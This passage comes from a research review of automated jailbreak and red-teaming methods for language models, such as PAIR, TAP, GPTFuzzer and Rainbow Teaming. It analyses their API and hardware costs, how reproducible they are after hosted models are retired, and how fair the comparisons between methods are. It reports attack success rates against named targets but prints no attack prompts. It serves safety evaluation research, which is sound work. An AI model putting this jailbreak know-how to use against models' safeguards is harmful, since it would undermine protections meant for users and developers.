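calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

The bill for a run is the sum of these charges for the attacker, target and judge. A model that runs on the team's own computers adds nothing to the bill, but it needs hardware, and papers seldom report what that hardware costs.

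The roles also use tokens differently. PAIR's attacker processes its instructions and a growing history on every call, while a judge processes instructions and an answer but may output only a number or a word.

### Why the judge can dominate the bill

PAIR calls its judge as often as its attacker, so an expensive judge can make up most of the total cost. If every call uses 1,000 tokens, the attacker and target each cost $0.50 per million tokens, and the judge costs $30 per million, then each attempt costs 3.1 cents, and the judge accounts for 97% of that.

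Using several judges has a similar effect. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites an attack program and three hosted models from different companies judge every answer. Producing two sets of 200 prompts cost $116 and took about 15.4 hours. The judges accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending, while the models that wrote the prompts cost very little. If the three judges cost the same, using only one would have cut the bill by 36% to 48%, but would have removed the protection of a majority vote.

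TAP calls its judge even more often because it also uses it to check whether prompts are off-topic. Against GPT-4, TAP averaged 28.8 target queries per request, which implies at least 58 judge calls. GPT-4 was also the judge, so TAP called it at least twice as often to judge as to answer.

Counting only target queries leaves out a pipeline's calls to other models. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which presents a pipeline that reuses successful attack methods, counts these other calls per starting request for several methods. In its first set of experiments, PAIR made about 15 and TAP about 45. In the second set, they averaged 39 and 116. TAP made about three times as many of these calls as PAIR in both sets, although Mehrotra and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer target queries. *JailbreakSkill* counts TAP's pruning and tree evaluation as attack calls, so its separate figure for judge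 calls understates how much judging TAP does.

Judging also takes time. Yu and colleagues timed their candidate judges on the same 1,540 responses, one after another. The last column uses each judge's speed to estimate its time for 50,000 responses, the query budget for one of GPTFuzzer's experiments on Llama 2 7B.

| Judge | Time for 1,540 responses | Estimated time for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 37 seconds | 20 minutes |
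| OpenAI's moderation service | 4 minutes 21 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| ChatGPT | 9 minutes 15 seconds | 5 hours |
| GPT-4 | 1 hour 27 minutes | 47 hours |

GPT-4 took about 141 times as long as RoBERTa. Sending requests in parallel would shorten the wait, but only up to the provider's rate limit. Yu and colleagues report that they often hit GPT-4's limit and had to wait, and they describe the API costs as significant. RoBERTa required hand-labelling up front.

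Yu and colleagues report using over 300 million ChatGPT tokens to develop GPTFuzzer and run their experiments. Most of these were probably used when ChatGPT was the target. In the experiments that tried each template on 100 questions, each mutator call led to 100 target queries.

### What PAIR's 3 cents and TAP's 3 dollars cover

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took 34 seconds and cost $0.026 on average, with Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target, through hosted services. It needed 366 MB of ordinary memory. GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 GB of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

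Mehrotra and colleagues give only an upper limit on TAP's cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, TAP cost less than $3 per harmful request against each of six hosted targets.

These figures don't show that TAP costs 100 times as much as PAIR, because the PAIR figure is an average and the TAP figure is a maximum. PAIR's target and judge were also small open-weight models, while TAP used GPT-4 as its judge and had targets that included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The PAIR figure includes the Mixtral calls, but Mehrotra and colleagues ran their TAP experiments on a machine with one A100, so TAP's Vicuna attacker may have added no API charge.

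PAIR's average also seems to cover only successful searches, while TAP's limit applies to every request. *TRACE* (2026) gives a simple way to include the cost of failures:

cost per success = average spend per request / attack success rate

PAIR's cost per success depended heavily on the target model. In its published results, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna, after an average of 10 queries, but on only 4 against Llama 2, after an average of 56. If each failure used all 90 queries, PAIR needed about 22 queries per success against Vicuna and about 2,200 against Llama 2. If $0.026 pays for 10 queries and the accompanying attacker and judge calls, and both targets cost the same per call, a success cost about 6 cents against Vicuna and nearly $6 against Llama 2.

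*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a category of harm. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the cost of a PAIR prompt. PAIR has to start again for each request, so a jailbreak that works on many requests can cost far more than a PAIR prompt and still be better value.

### Rainbow Teaming's hardware

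Samvelyan and colleagues report the model calls and hardware Rainbow Teaming used, but not its cost in dollars. Each iteration takes two mutator calls, one target call and four judge calls, so judging accounts for 57% of the calls. A run of 2,000 iterations makes 14,000 calls, each processing a batch of prompts. With the usual batch size of 16, that is 224,000 generations. The paper's list of settings gives a batch size of 32, which would double the total.

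The team had access to between 128 and 256 A100s during the project, and a run typically took about two days. The paper doesn't specify how many GPUs each run used. A two-day run on 128 GPUs would use 6,144 GPU-hours.

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extensive computing resources, unlike simpler methods such as PAIR. They consider it competitive with paying people to write prompts, and note that prompts from earlier in a run can enlarge the final dataset. They also expect the method to need less computation as models improve, because a judge that was accurate with one call instead of four would reduce the total per iteration from seven calls to four.

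### Three tools on the same 18 requests

Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, measured both success and cost in a comparison presented at a Brazilian security symposium in 2026. They tested three tools on 18 HarmBench requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the final judge:

- AttnGCG is a variant of GCG and also needs access to the target's internals.
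- GPTFuzzer used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its mutator and its own RoBERTa classifier as the in-loop judge.
- PAPILLON is a later fuzzing method that starts without human-written templates and tailors each new one to a single request. GPT-3.5 Turbo was both its mutator and its second in-loop judge, after a RoBERTa classifier.

| Tool | Successes | Time | Target queries | GPT-3.5 Turbo tokens | API bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
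| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | Not reported | None | None |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 988,160 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3,788,181 | $2.70 |

GPTFuzzer's API bill comes to about 3 cents per success and PAPILLON's to about 68 cents, mainly because GPTFuzzer spreads the cost of writing each new template by trying it on all 18 requests. Martignago and colleagues count 9,033 mutator requests for PAPILLON and 500 for GPTFuzzer, although elsewhere they give GPTFuzzer's total as 1,709. PAPILLON made 16,858 paid API requests in all, which leaves about 7,800, or nearly half, for its second judge.

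The comparison probably exaggerates GPTFuzzer's advantage. For each request, the team checked GPTFuzzer's apparent successes until Llama Guard 3 confirmed one, but they checked only PAPILLON's best-scoring attempt. They also allowed PAPILLON 500 queries per request, while its developers recommend 100 and report diminishing returns after that. A smaller budget would probably have reduced the cost without losing many successes. The success rates are also rough, because the test covered only 18 requests and no human checked the judge.

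The API bills also leave out the target and the classifiers, which ran on the team's own server with a 96 GB GPU. AttnGCG had no API bill, but it used up to 41.6 GB of GPU memory and was the slowest of the three.

### Have cheap hosted models weakened the case for open weights?

API prices are now low enough that using an open-weight attacker or mutator saves little money in small runs. Martignago and colleagues point out that a local mutator would eliminate the API bill, which was 47 cents in their GPTFuzzer run, but would need more GPU memory.

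Larger runs are also affordable at hosted prices. The Brazilian team paid an average of $0.48 to $0.71 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At those rates, the 300 million tokens used for GPTFuzzer would cost roughly $140 to $210, although Yu and colleagues probably paid more at 2023 prices. If each of Rainbow Teaming's 224,000 generations used 1,000 tokens, a run would cost about $110 to $160 at the same rates. This is a rough guide, because the paper gives no token counts and GPT-3.5 Turbo might not perform as well as Llama 2 70B.

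The attacker's cost isn't always negligible. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) used Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash to attack six targets in long conversations. The attacker accounted for 31% of the listed costs, and calls to the targets made up the larger share. The list omits the jury of judges, which debates before voting, so the attacker's share of the full cost was presumably lower.

Hosted models also vary widely in price. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested models as autonomous attackers on AI-security challenges, a different task from writing jailbreak prompts. An average run cost $0.13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $6.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest success rate. Failed runs cost up to $133.35, and successful runs up to about $6. A team that needs the strongest hosted model, or expects many failures, still has a reason to look for a cheaper option.

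A cheap model is also of little use if it refuses the task. Martignago and colleagues tried the newer GPT-4o-mini as PAPILLON's mutator, but it refused much more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they went back to the older model.

The cost argument for small models is still strongest when a pipeline calls them constantly. *ASTRA* (2025), a pipeline that stores and reuses attack strategies, uses more tokens per turn than PAIR but fewer per success, according to its own comparison. The paper suggests replacing some of its internal models with small fine-tuned ones to reduce the cost further. GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa judge shows how much time such a model can save, mainly because of its size. A 70-billion-parameter open-weight judge would need far more hardware.

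### Which choices did teams attribute to cost?

Few researchers say they chose open-weight models for their low cost. The table separates the reasons researchers gave from cases where cost is only a plausible explanation.

| Choice | Did the team give cost as a reason? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT as GPTFuzzer's mutator | Yes, as a balance between performance and cost |
| RoBERTa as GPTFuzzer's judge | Yes, along with speed and accuracy |
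| Public services for PAIR's models | Yes, along with reproducibility |
| Vicuna instead of Mixtral as PAIR's attacker | Only as a suggestion for teams with limited computing power |
| Llama Guard as PAIR's judge | No; they wanted few false positives and an open model |
| Vicuna as TAP's attacker | No; it was PAIR's default, and they wanted a model that would not refuse |
| GPT-4 as TAP's judge | No; it was PAIR's default |
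| Llama 2 70B as Rainbow Teaming's mutator and judge | No reason given |
| Gemma as AutoDAN-Turbo's in-loop judge | No; they wanted consistency |

Yu and colleagues made the clearest choice of a prompt-writing model based on cost, picking a hosted one even though their server had eight A100s. Cost may have influenced the other choices too. For example, replacing GPT-4 with Llama Guard must have made PAIR's judging much cheaper. Several of Rainbow Teaming's researchers worked at Meta, which had developed Llama 2 and could run it without paying another company for each call.

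Mehrotra and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus on their second set of requests, citing "resource constraints". At less than $3 per request, running TAP on all 123 would have cost less than $369 for each model, so they may have been short of time as much as money.

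## Can a result be repeated once a hosted model has changed?

Usually not exactly. A team that tries to repeat a published result with hosted models can run into four obstacles:

- Random sampling: a model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can respond differently to the same prompt.
- Silent change: the provider alters what runs behind a model's name but keeps the name.
- Replacement: the provider releases a new snapshot, and later experiments use that one.
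- Withdrawal: the provider stops offering the model.

Each of these can affect the attacker, the target or the judge. Researchers have three common safeguards, and none of them helps with withdrawal.

| Obstacle | Dated snapshot | Fixed seed | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No help | Helps if the service accepts a seed | Removes most of it |
| Silent change | Stops a name from moving to a new model | No help | No help |
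| Replacement | Shows which version a team used | No help | No help |
| Withdrawal | No help | No help | No help |

Dated snapshots matter because a provider can point an undated name at different models over time. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a history of the company's model shutdowns, first lists "gpt-3.5-turbo" as the recommended replacement for the 0613 snapshot and later as another name for the 0125 snapshot. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", the model could be any of several, depending on when the team ran its experiments.

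A snapshot date doesn't fix everything that can affect a model's responses. Chao and colleagues note that a model may respond differently through the API than on the provider's website, because the API may have internal settings that users can't see. A provider could presumably change those settings without issuing a new snapshot.

A *seed* is the starting number for a program's random choices. The same seed gives the same choices only if the model's probabilities are also the same. Temperature zero removes the random choice, but small rounding differences between machines can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ. Setting the target's temperature to zero also doesn't make a whole pipeline repeatable. For example, PAIR's attacker runs at temperature 1, so the target receives different prompts in each run.

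Some providers no longer let users set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the setting for every Claude model, and earlier API versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later. So a team can't run the usual zero-temperature test on a recent Claude model.

### TAP's rerun of PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR again as a baseline for TAP. They used Vicuna-13B as the attacker, GPT-4 as the judge and the same 50 requests as the first version of the PAIR paper, but got different success rates.

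| Target | Success rate, original | Success rate, rerun | Queries per success, original | Queries per success, rerun (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 94% | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 0% | 33.8 | No successes |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% | 15.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 72% | 86% | 14.6 | 22.3 |

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the attacker's randomness, or changes in the target or judge over time, may explain the differences.

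Chance could explain most of these differences. With 50 requests per run, the standard error of the difference for GPT-3.5 is about 10 points, much more than the 4-point gap. The largest gap, 14 points for PaLM 2, is about 1.7 standard errors. For Llama 2, one run had five successes and the other had none. If five successes fell at random across two runs of equal size, all five would land in the same run about 6% of the time. These calculations treat the runs as independent, and comparing them request by request might reveal a difference that the calculations miss.

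Vicuna and Llama 2 have fixed weights, so a change in the target can't explain their gaps. The judge may explain part of them. There were so few successes against Llama 2 that even a few false positives in the original run would account for much of the gap.

The query counts give a little more evidence that the hosted models changed. The rerun's published averages include failed requests, while the original ones don't. Mehrotra and colleagues believe this is why theirs are higher. The table removes this difference by assuming that each failure used all 60 queries that PAIR allowed. Llama 2's average of exactly 60.0 queries, with no successes, supports the assumption. On this estimate, successes against Vicuna took the same number of queries in both runs, but those against all three hosted targets took more in the rerun. A weaker attacker or a stricter judge would probably have raised Vicuna's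 count too. The pattern therefore fits a change in the hosted targets, but it could also be chance, because neither paper reports how much the counts vary between requests.

Fuller records of model versions might have settled the question. Chao and colleagues give a version for PaLM 2 in their list of targets, but not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues' list gives versions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not for PaLM 2. No hosted target has a version in both lists, and both teams describe the judge only as GPT-4.

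### Ten verdicts on the same attack

Mehrotra and colleagues also had to handle randomness in the judge, because OpenAI's API did not allow deterministic sampling at the time. When they tested whether jailbreaks found on one target also worked on others, they asked GPT-4 for ten verdicts on each attempt and counted a success if any verdict was positive.

This rule makes success more likely but doesn't always make the result more stable. If the verdicts are independent, a response with a 10% chance of passing a single call would pass under this rule 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A single call would reject it 90% of the time, and a majority vote would almost always reject it.

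Clear refusals seem to have been unaffected. The team tried 285 jailbreaks from other targets on Llama 2, and none counted as a success, even though each received ten verdicts. The rule probably matters most for evasive or partly compliant responses.

In the same experiment, GCG's prompts worked less often on GPT models than earlier papers had reported. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's continuous, unannounced updates were the reason. Chao and colleagues had already suggested that providers might have patched their models against GCG.

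The figures in these two papers are weak evidence for this. Between the first PAIR paper and the TAP paper, the success rate of GCG prompts found on Vicuna fell from 10% to 8% on GPT-3.5 and from 4% to 0% on GPT-4, a difference of only one or two prompts each. On PaLM 2 it rose from 6% to 16%, possibly because of the ten-verdict rule.

### From one GPT-3.5 snapshot to the next

The evidence that replacing a snapshot can change results is much clearer. Liu and colleagues reprint HarmBench's success rates for two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in June and November 2023.

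| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46.8% | 35.0% |
| TAP | 47.7% | 39.2% |
| TAP prompts transferred from another target | 62.3% | 47.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG prompts transferred from other models | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 21.3% | 33.0% |

Only the target changed here; the attacker and the judge stayed the same. *HarmBench* (2024) generates the targets' responses without random sampling and judges most of them with its own fixed classifier. PAIR's drop of 11.8 points on 400 requests is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

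The newer snapshot complied with more plain requests than the older one but resisted nearly all the human-written jailbreaks. Many such jailbreaks were public, so OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse them, though the figures alone are not enough to confirm this. No single correction would convert results from one snapshot to the other, because some success rates rose and others fell.

The change also affects how useful the attacks appear. PAIR's success rate was 25.5 points above the rate for plain requests on the older snapshot, but only 2 points above it on the newer one. TAP's advantage fell from 26.4 points to 6.2. A team that tested only the newer snapshot could reasonably conclude that PAIR was hardly worth running.

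Other replacements made little difference. Between Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, PAIR's success rate went from 4.8% to 2.8% and TAP's from 2.0% to 2.5%. The rates on Claude 2 were already so low that they had little room to fall.

### Fixed weights don't guarantee the same result

Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR and TAP, using HarmBench's 400 requests and final classifier, so their results can be compared with HarmBench's for both open-weight and hosted targets.

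| Target | PAIR, HarmBench | PAIR, rerun | TAP, HarmBench | TAP, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.0% | 18.4% | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 14.5% | 6.9% | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 33.0% | 31.6% | 36.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini Pro, undated | 35.1% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 57.4% |

The two sets of results agree closely on the dated GPT-4 Turbo snapshot and differ most on Gemini Pro, which has no date in either set. This pattern suggests version drift, but drift can't explain all of the differences. PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 70B changed by 7.6 points, nearly as much as its rate against Gemini Pro, even though the Llama weights were the same.

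The experimental set-up is a likely cause, since Liu and colleagues set their own limits on iterations and response length. If such differences can move a success rate by 7 or 8 points, only TAP's 18.6-point rise on Gemini Pro stands out, and it doesn't prove that Google changed the model.

### When the judge changes

A new judge can change a success rate even if every response stays the same. In the PAIR team's test of candidate judges, GPT-4-0613 flagged 49 of the 100 responses and GPT-4 Turbo 0125 flagged 25, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have nearly halved the success rate. Random sampling had a much smaller effect on GPT-4-0613's verdicts in the LatentBreak experiments.

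Neither experiment measures silent drift, because neither compares verdicts that the same snapshot gave months apart. A team could measure it cheaply by saving a few hundred responses and having the same hosted judge score them again every month. The team would first need to collect several verdicts on each response to see how much they normally vary.

*HarmBench* gives the risk of such changes as a reason to avoid hosted judges. It cautions that closed models "can change under the hood without warning" and might be unavailable within a year. GPT-4-0613 remained available for more than two and a half years after the paper appeared, but GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613, one of the benchmark's targets, was withdrawn after seven months.

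### Which versions can researchers still use?

By December 2026, providers had withdrawn most of the hosted models in the early papers. The table gives their status on the providers' own APIs.

| Model version | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | Target for TAP; candidate judge for GPTFuzzer | Shut down 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Target in HarmBench | Shut down 28 September 2026 |
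| GPT-4-0613 | Target for TAP; judge for LatentBreak | Shut down 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | Target for TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo | Shut down in 2026 (OpenAI lists both 26 March and 23 October) |
| GPT-4 Turbo 0125 | Candidate judge for PAIR | Shut down 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | Target for TAP | Shut down 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini | Candidate judge for ATTCK-R | Available until 14 January 2027 |
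| Claude 2 and 2.1 | Targets for PAIR | Retired 21 July 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Target for TAP | Retired 5 January 2026; available on request |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Target for Hagendorff and colleagues | Retired 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 | Targets for Franco | Available |

The September and October 2026 dates for OpenAI's models come from its published schedule. The models no longer appear in the list of upcoming shutdowns that OpenAI published in November.

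Google's list gives 1 June 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to AI Tools History Archive, a website that tracks such changes. PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both targets for TAP, are older, so Google has very likely withdrawn them too.

If TAP's seven hosted targets have all been retired, Vicuna and Llama 2 are the only two of its nine targets that anyone can still run. Even those experiments can't be repeated exactly, because TAP's judge was GPT-4, and OpenAI has shut down both of its original GPT-4 snapshots. GPTFuzzer has a similar problem with its mutator, ChatGPT, because the GPT-3.5 models behind it in 2023 are gone.

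Losing a judge or attacker can be more serious than losing a target. A withdrawn target is no longer in general use, so its weaknesses matter less in practice. But if a judge is withdrawn, a team can't score new attacks the same way it scored old ones.

A model may sometimes remain available after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI says developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Microsoft publishes separate retirement dates for the OpenAI models it hosts, and Anthropic's cloud partners can also set their own. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant access to Claude 3 Opus liberally. It makes no such promise for other models, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

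Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers can no longer use it in comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but outside researchers can't use them until it does.

Notice periods can also be shorter than a research project. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots only three months ahead. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for models with "preview" in their names, which included both GPT-4 Turbo snapshots in the table.

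### Were PAIR's experiments "completely reproducible"?

Using an open judge makes only the judging step of PAIR reproducible, although the 2024 revision of the paper says it makes the experiments "completely reproducible". A team that has the original prompts and responses can run Llama Guard, the open judge, on them again and should get nearly the same verdicts. A team can no longer do this with GPT-4 as the judge.

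Even when the judge is open, hosted target models can still change, and several of PAIR's targets were hosted. PAIR's attacker, Mixtral, was open-weight but ran through a public service, so another team can't easily check that its own copy runs the same way. For example, the service may have used *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory and can slightly change its output.

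When all the models are open-weight, it is realistic to aim for a similar success rate, but not for the same prompts. If PAIR's true success rate against Vicuna is 88%, two independent runs on 100 requests each would have success rates within about 9 percentage points of each other 95% of the time.

Changing the models can also reverse a finding about the method. In the first version of their paper, Chao and colleagues tested PAIR with Vicuna as the attacker, PaLM 2 as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions barely changed the success rate, from 72% to 70%, while removing the self-assessment step cut it to 56%. In the revised version, with different models in all three roles, removing the examples lowered the success rate more than removing the self-assessment did. Both tests were small, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

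### What a team needs to save

A team that wants others to be able to check its results should keep:

- the weights of every open-weight model it used, or a checksum that identifies the exact files
- the quantisation and the software that ran each model
- all the prompts, including system prompts, the attacker's and judge's instructions, and the templates that format conversations
- the sampling settings, including temperature, seeds and the maximum length of a response
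- the transcripts, with every prompt, response and verdict, the date, and the full name of the model.

With hosted models, transcripts are the most important of these because no one can recreate them after a shutdown. They should include failed attempts, since a judge may have missed some jailbreaks. A PAIR run on 100 requests makes at most 9,000 attempts, so storing them all at 2 kilobytes each would take only 18 megabytes at most. Teams may have to restrict access because the transcripts contain working jailbreaks and harmful responses.

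If a provider announces that it will retire a hosted judge, the team can score the same saved responses with the old judge and its replacement while both are available. This would show how much of a later change in success rates comes from the new judge.

After a hosted model is shut down, researchers depend on records that others happened to keep. One user on OpenAI's developer forum was looking for archived outputs and API logs from GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613. With such records, researchers could use a new judge to score old responses, but they couldn't find out how the model would have answered a new prompt.

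## Are competing methods tested with the same attacker and judge?

When Chao and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Mixtral as PAIR's attacker and changed nothing else, the success rate against Vicuna rose from 69% to 88%. If another team ran a new method with Mixtral but PAIR with GPT-3.5, it could report a 19-point improvement even if the new method was no better than PAIR. Giving the new method a more lenient final judge or a more accurate in-loop judge could mislead readers in the same way.

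To measure what a method contributes, a team has to give every method the same models, requests and number of attempts. The best-known comparisons vary in how fully they used the same models across methods. "Not stated" means the answer is unclear from the description of the set-up.

| Comparison | Same attacker? | Same in-loop judge? | Same final judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP and PAIR, by Mehrotra and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
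| Rainbow Teaming and JailbreakBench's PAIR, by Samvelyan and colleagues | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming and PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator, by the same team | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo and reruns of PAIR and TAP, by Liu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo and HarmBench's figures for PAIR and TAP, by the same team | No | No | Yes |

### TAP against PAIR

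TAP's comparison with PAIR is the best controlled of these because Mehrotra and colleagues used PAIR's default attacker and judge for both methods. They also chose TAP's settings so that the two methods would exchange a similar number of queries and tokens with the target.

The budgets still differed on difficult requests, because PAIR stopped after 60 queries while TAP could send several hundred. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests with an average of 116.2 queries, and PAIR succeeded on 24% with an average of 55.0. But extra queries probably don't explain TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo. The team ran a non-branching version of TAP 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. Each run could last up to 10 rounds, which allowed 400 queries in total, about the same as full TAP. This version succeeded on 48% of requests, compared with 84% for full TAP and 44% for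 PAIR.

TAP's 36-point lead over PAIR on unfiltered Claude is an unreliable measure of how much better it is against that model. When Llama Guard replaced Claude's unsafe responses with refusals, TAP's success rate fell to 44% but PAIR's doubled to 48%. A filter that only blocks answers should not help an attack, and PAIR's rise is about 2.6 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce.

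### Figures copied from benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench publish results for PAIR and other methods, and some later papers reuse these figures instead of running the methods again. Each benchmark uses the same requests and final judge for every method, but its figure for PAIR also depends on which attacker its developers used. JailbreakBench used Mixtral, which is also the attacker in the revised PAIR paper. The two papers share several authors.

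Liu and colleagues reprint HarmBench's results for 16 baselines beside their own for AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo averages 76.2% across the targets, TAP 45.2% and PAIR 40.7%. In this table, AutoDAN-Turbo used Gemma 1.1 as both attacker and in-loop judge. Google released that model in April 2024, two months after HarmBench appeared, so HarmBench must have used other models for PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo's learning passes also gave it a much larger budget. Its 31-point lead over TAP therefore reflects differences in method, models and budget.

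The team reran PAIR and TAP and gave every method the same total number of iterations, but they name an attacker only for AutoDAN-Turbo. They write that Gemma was the scorer "throughout", which may or may not include the competing methods.

The extra iterations seem to have barely improved PAIR's results. On the five targets with results from both sources, PAIR averaged 21.4% in HarmBench's tests and 22.7% in the rerun. One possible reason is that the team used temperature zero. If that setting also applied to PAIR's attacker, more iterations would have produced few new prompts.

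### Rainbow Teaming's rerun of PAIR

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two versions of PAIR on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. One was the benchmark's own version, which used Mixtral as the attacker. The other used Rainbow Teaming's Llama 2 70B mutator as the attacker.

| Method | Model that wrote the prompts | Prompts | Requests broken, benchmark's classifier | Requests broken, Llama Guard |
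|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, benchmark's version | Mixtral | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| PAIR, rerun | Llama 2 70B | 2,000 | 1 | 11 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B | 1,000 | 7 | 41 |

The rerun is a better test of the method because the same model wrote both sets of prompts. The evidence from the benchmark's classifier is weak, though, because two equally good methods would split eight successes 7–1 or 8–0 by chance about 7% of the time. The 30-point gap in Llama Guard's count is about 5 standard errors, but Llama Guard isn't a neutral judge because it normally helps steer Rainbow Teaming's search.

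Rainbow Teaming broke more requests with half as many prompts, but its count of 1,000 appears to include only the prompts in the finished archive, not the candidates it discarded. The counts therefore don't show which method made more attempts.

The lead over the Mixtral version is only three requests, or about one standard error. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how many prompts succeeded for that version, which suggests they copied the result from JailbreakBench. In their own runs, they sampled four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. If JailbreakBench sampled only one response per prompt, the comparison favoured Rainbow Teaming.

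The target was probably Llama 2 7B. The paper doesn't name it beside these results, but its fine-tuning experiment uses that model and refers back to this comparison. PAIR's four successes also match the 4% that Chao and colleagues report against Llama 2. Llama 2 is unusually resistant, so the methods might rank differently on other targets.

Comparing two methods with the same model may not be entirely fair, because each method may work best with the model used to develop it. Chao and colleagues developed PAIR's instructions with Vicuna and Mixtral, while Samvelyan and colleagues developed theirs with Llama 2 70B. Running both methods with each of these models would show whether one method is better in general or whether the result depends on the model.

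### Rival methods with the same attacker and judge

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 37 published attacks in a single framework and tested most of them on 20 recent models. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the attacker or mutator except in attacks that needed a model to interpret images. The tests used HarmBench requests and counted only the judge's top score of 5 as a success.

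This removes the most obvious confound, but the results are the reverse of those in the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. The table gives average success rates. Those for OpenRT were calculated from its published results.

| Method | Liu and colleagues, 8 targets | Wang and colleagues, 20 targets |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57.7% | 9.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| TAP | 26.0% | 57.0% |
| PAIR | 22.8% | 75.5% |

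PAIR also beat TAP on 17 of OpenRT's 20 targets, although TAP had a clear lead in its own paper. A stronger attacker may have narrowed the gap. TAP removes off-topic prompts, which Vicuna often wrote, and this helps less when the attacker stays on topic. That would explain a smaller lead for TAP, but not an 18-point deficit.

The rebuilt methods may also differ from the originals. Wang and colleagues classify AutoDAN-Turbo as guided by genetic search and gradients, which are computed from a model's internals, but the original uses neither and needs only the target's text responses. They also classify Rainbow Teaming as a multi-turn attack, although the original sends single prompts. These discrepancies could be mistakes in the paper's table rather than in the code.

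AutoDAN-Turbo's token use suggests a larger difference. Against GPT-5.2, it used at most about 3.3 million tokens and succeeded on 21.5% of requests. The published rates fit a test set of 200 requests, which would mean 157 failures. With the original limit of 150 attempts per request, those failures alone would have taken 23,550 attempts, leaving at most about 140 tokens for each, too few for an attack prompt, a response and a judgement. The rebuilt version therefore made far fewer attempts than the original, unless the judge wrongly ended many searches early or the token total doesn't cover all 200 requests. AutoDAN-Reasoning, a later method from two of AutoDAN-Turbo's developers, averaged an 87% success rate in the same framework.

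A simpler possible explanation for Rainbow Teaming's low score is that OpenRT's test uses specific requests, while the method explores broad categories of risk. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less likely than other methods to find a prompt for a specific request. In their own experiments, more than 90% of the archived prompts worked against Llama 2 7B, but the method found working prompts for only 7 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, as judged by the benchmark's classifier.

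This doesn't explain why Rainbow Teaming's success rate varies so widely between targets. It succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview but only 5.5% to Mistral Large 3, which was highly vulnerable to many of the other attacks.

Wang and colleagues also report that Rainbow Teaming produced nearly identical prompts for different requests. They measured variety among the prompts that succeeded against GPT-5.2, where Rainbow Teaming's success rate was 0.5%. In a set of 200 requests, that is one success, with no second prompt to compare it to, so the result is not evidence that Rainbow Teaming's prompts lack variety.

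### How much can a rebuilt attack differ from the original?

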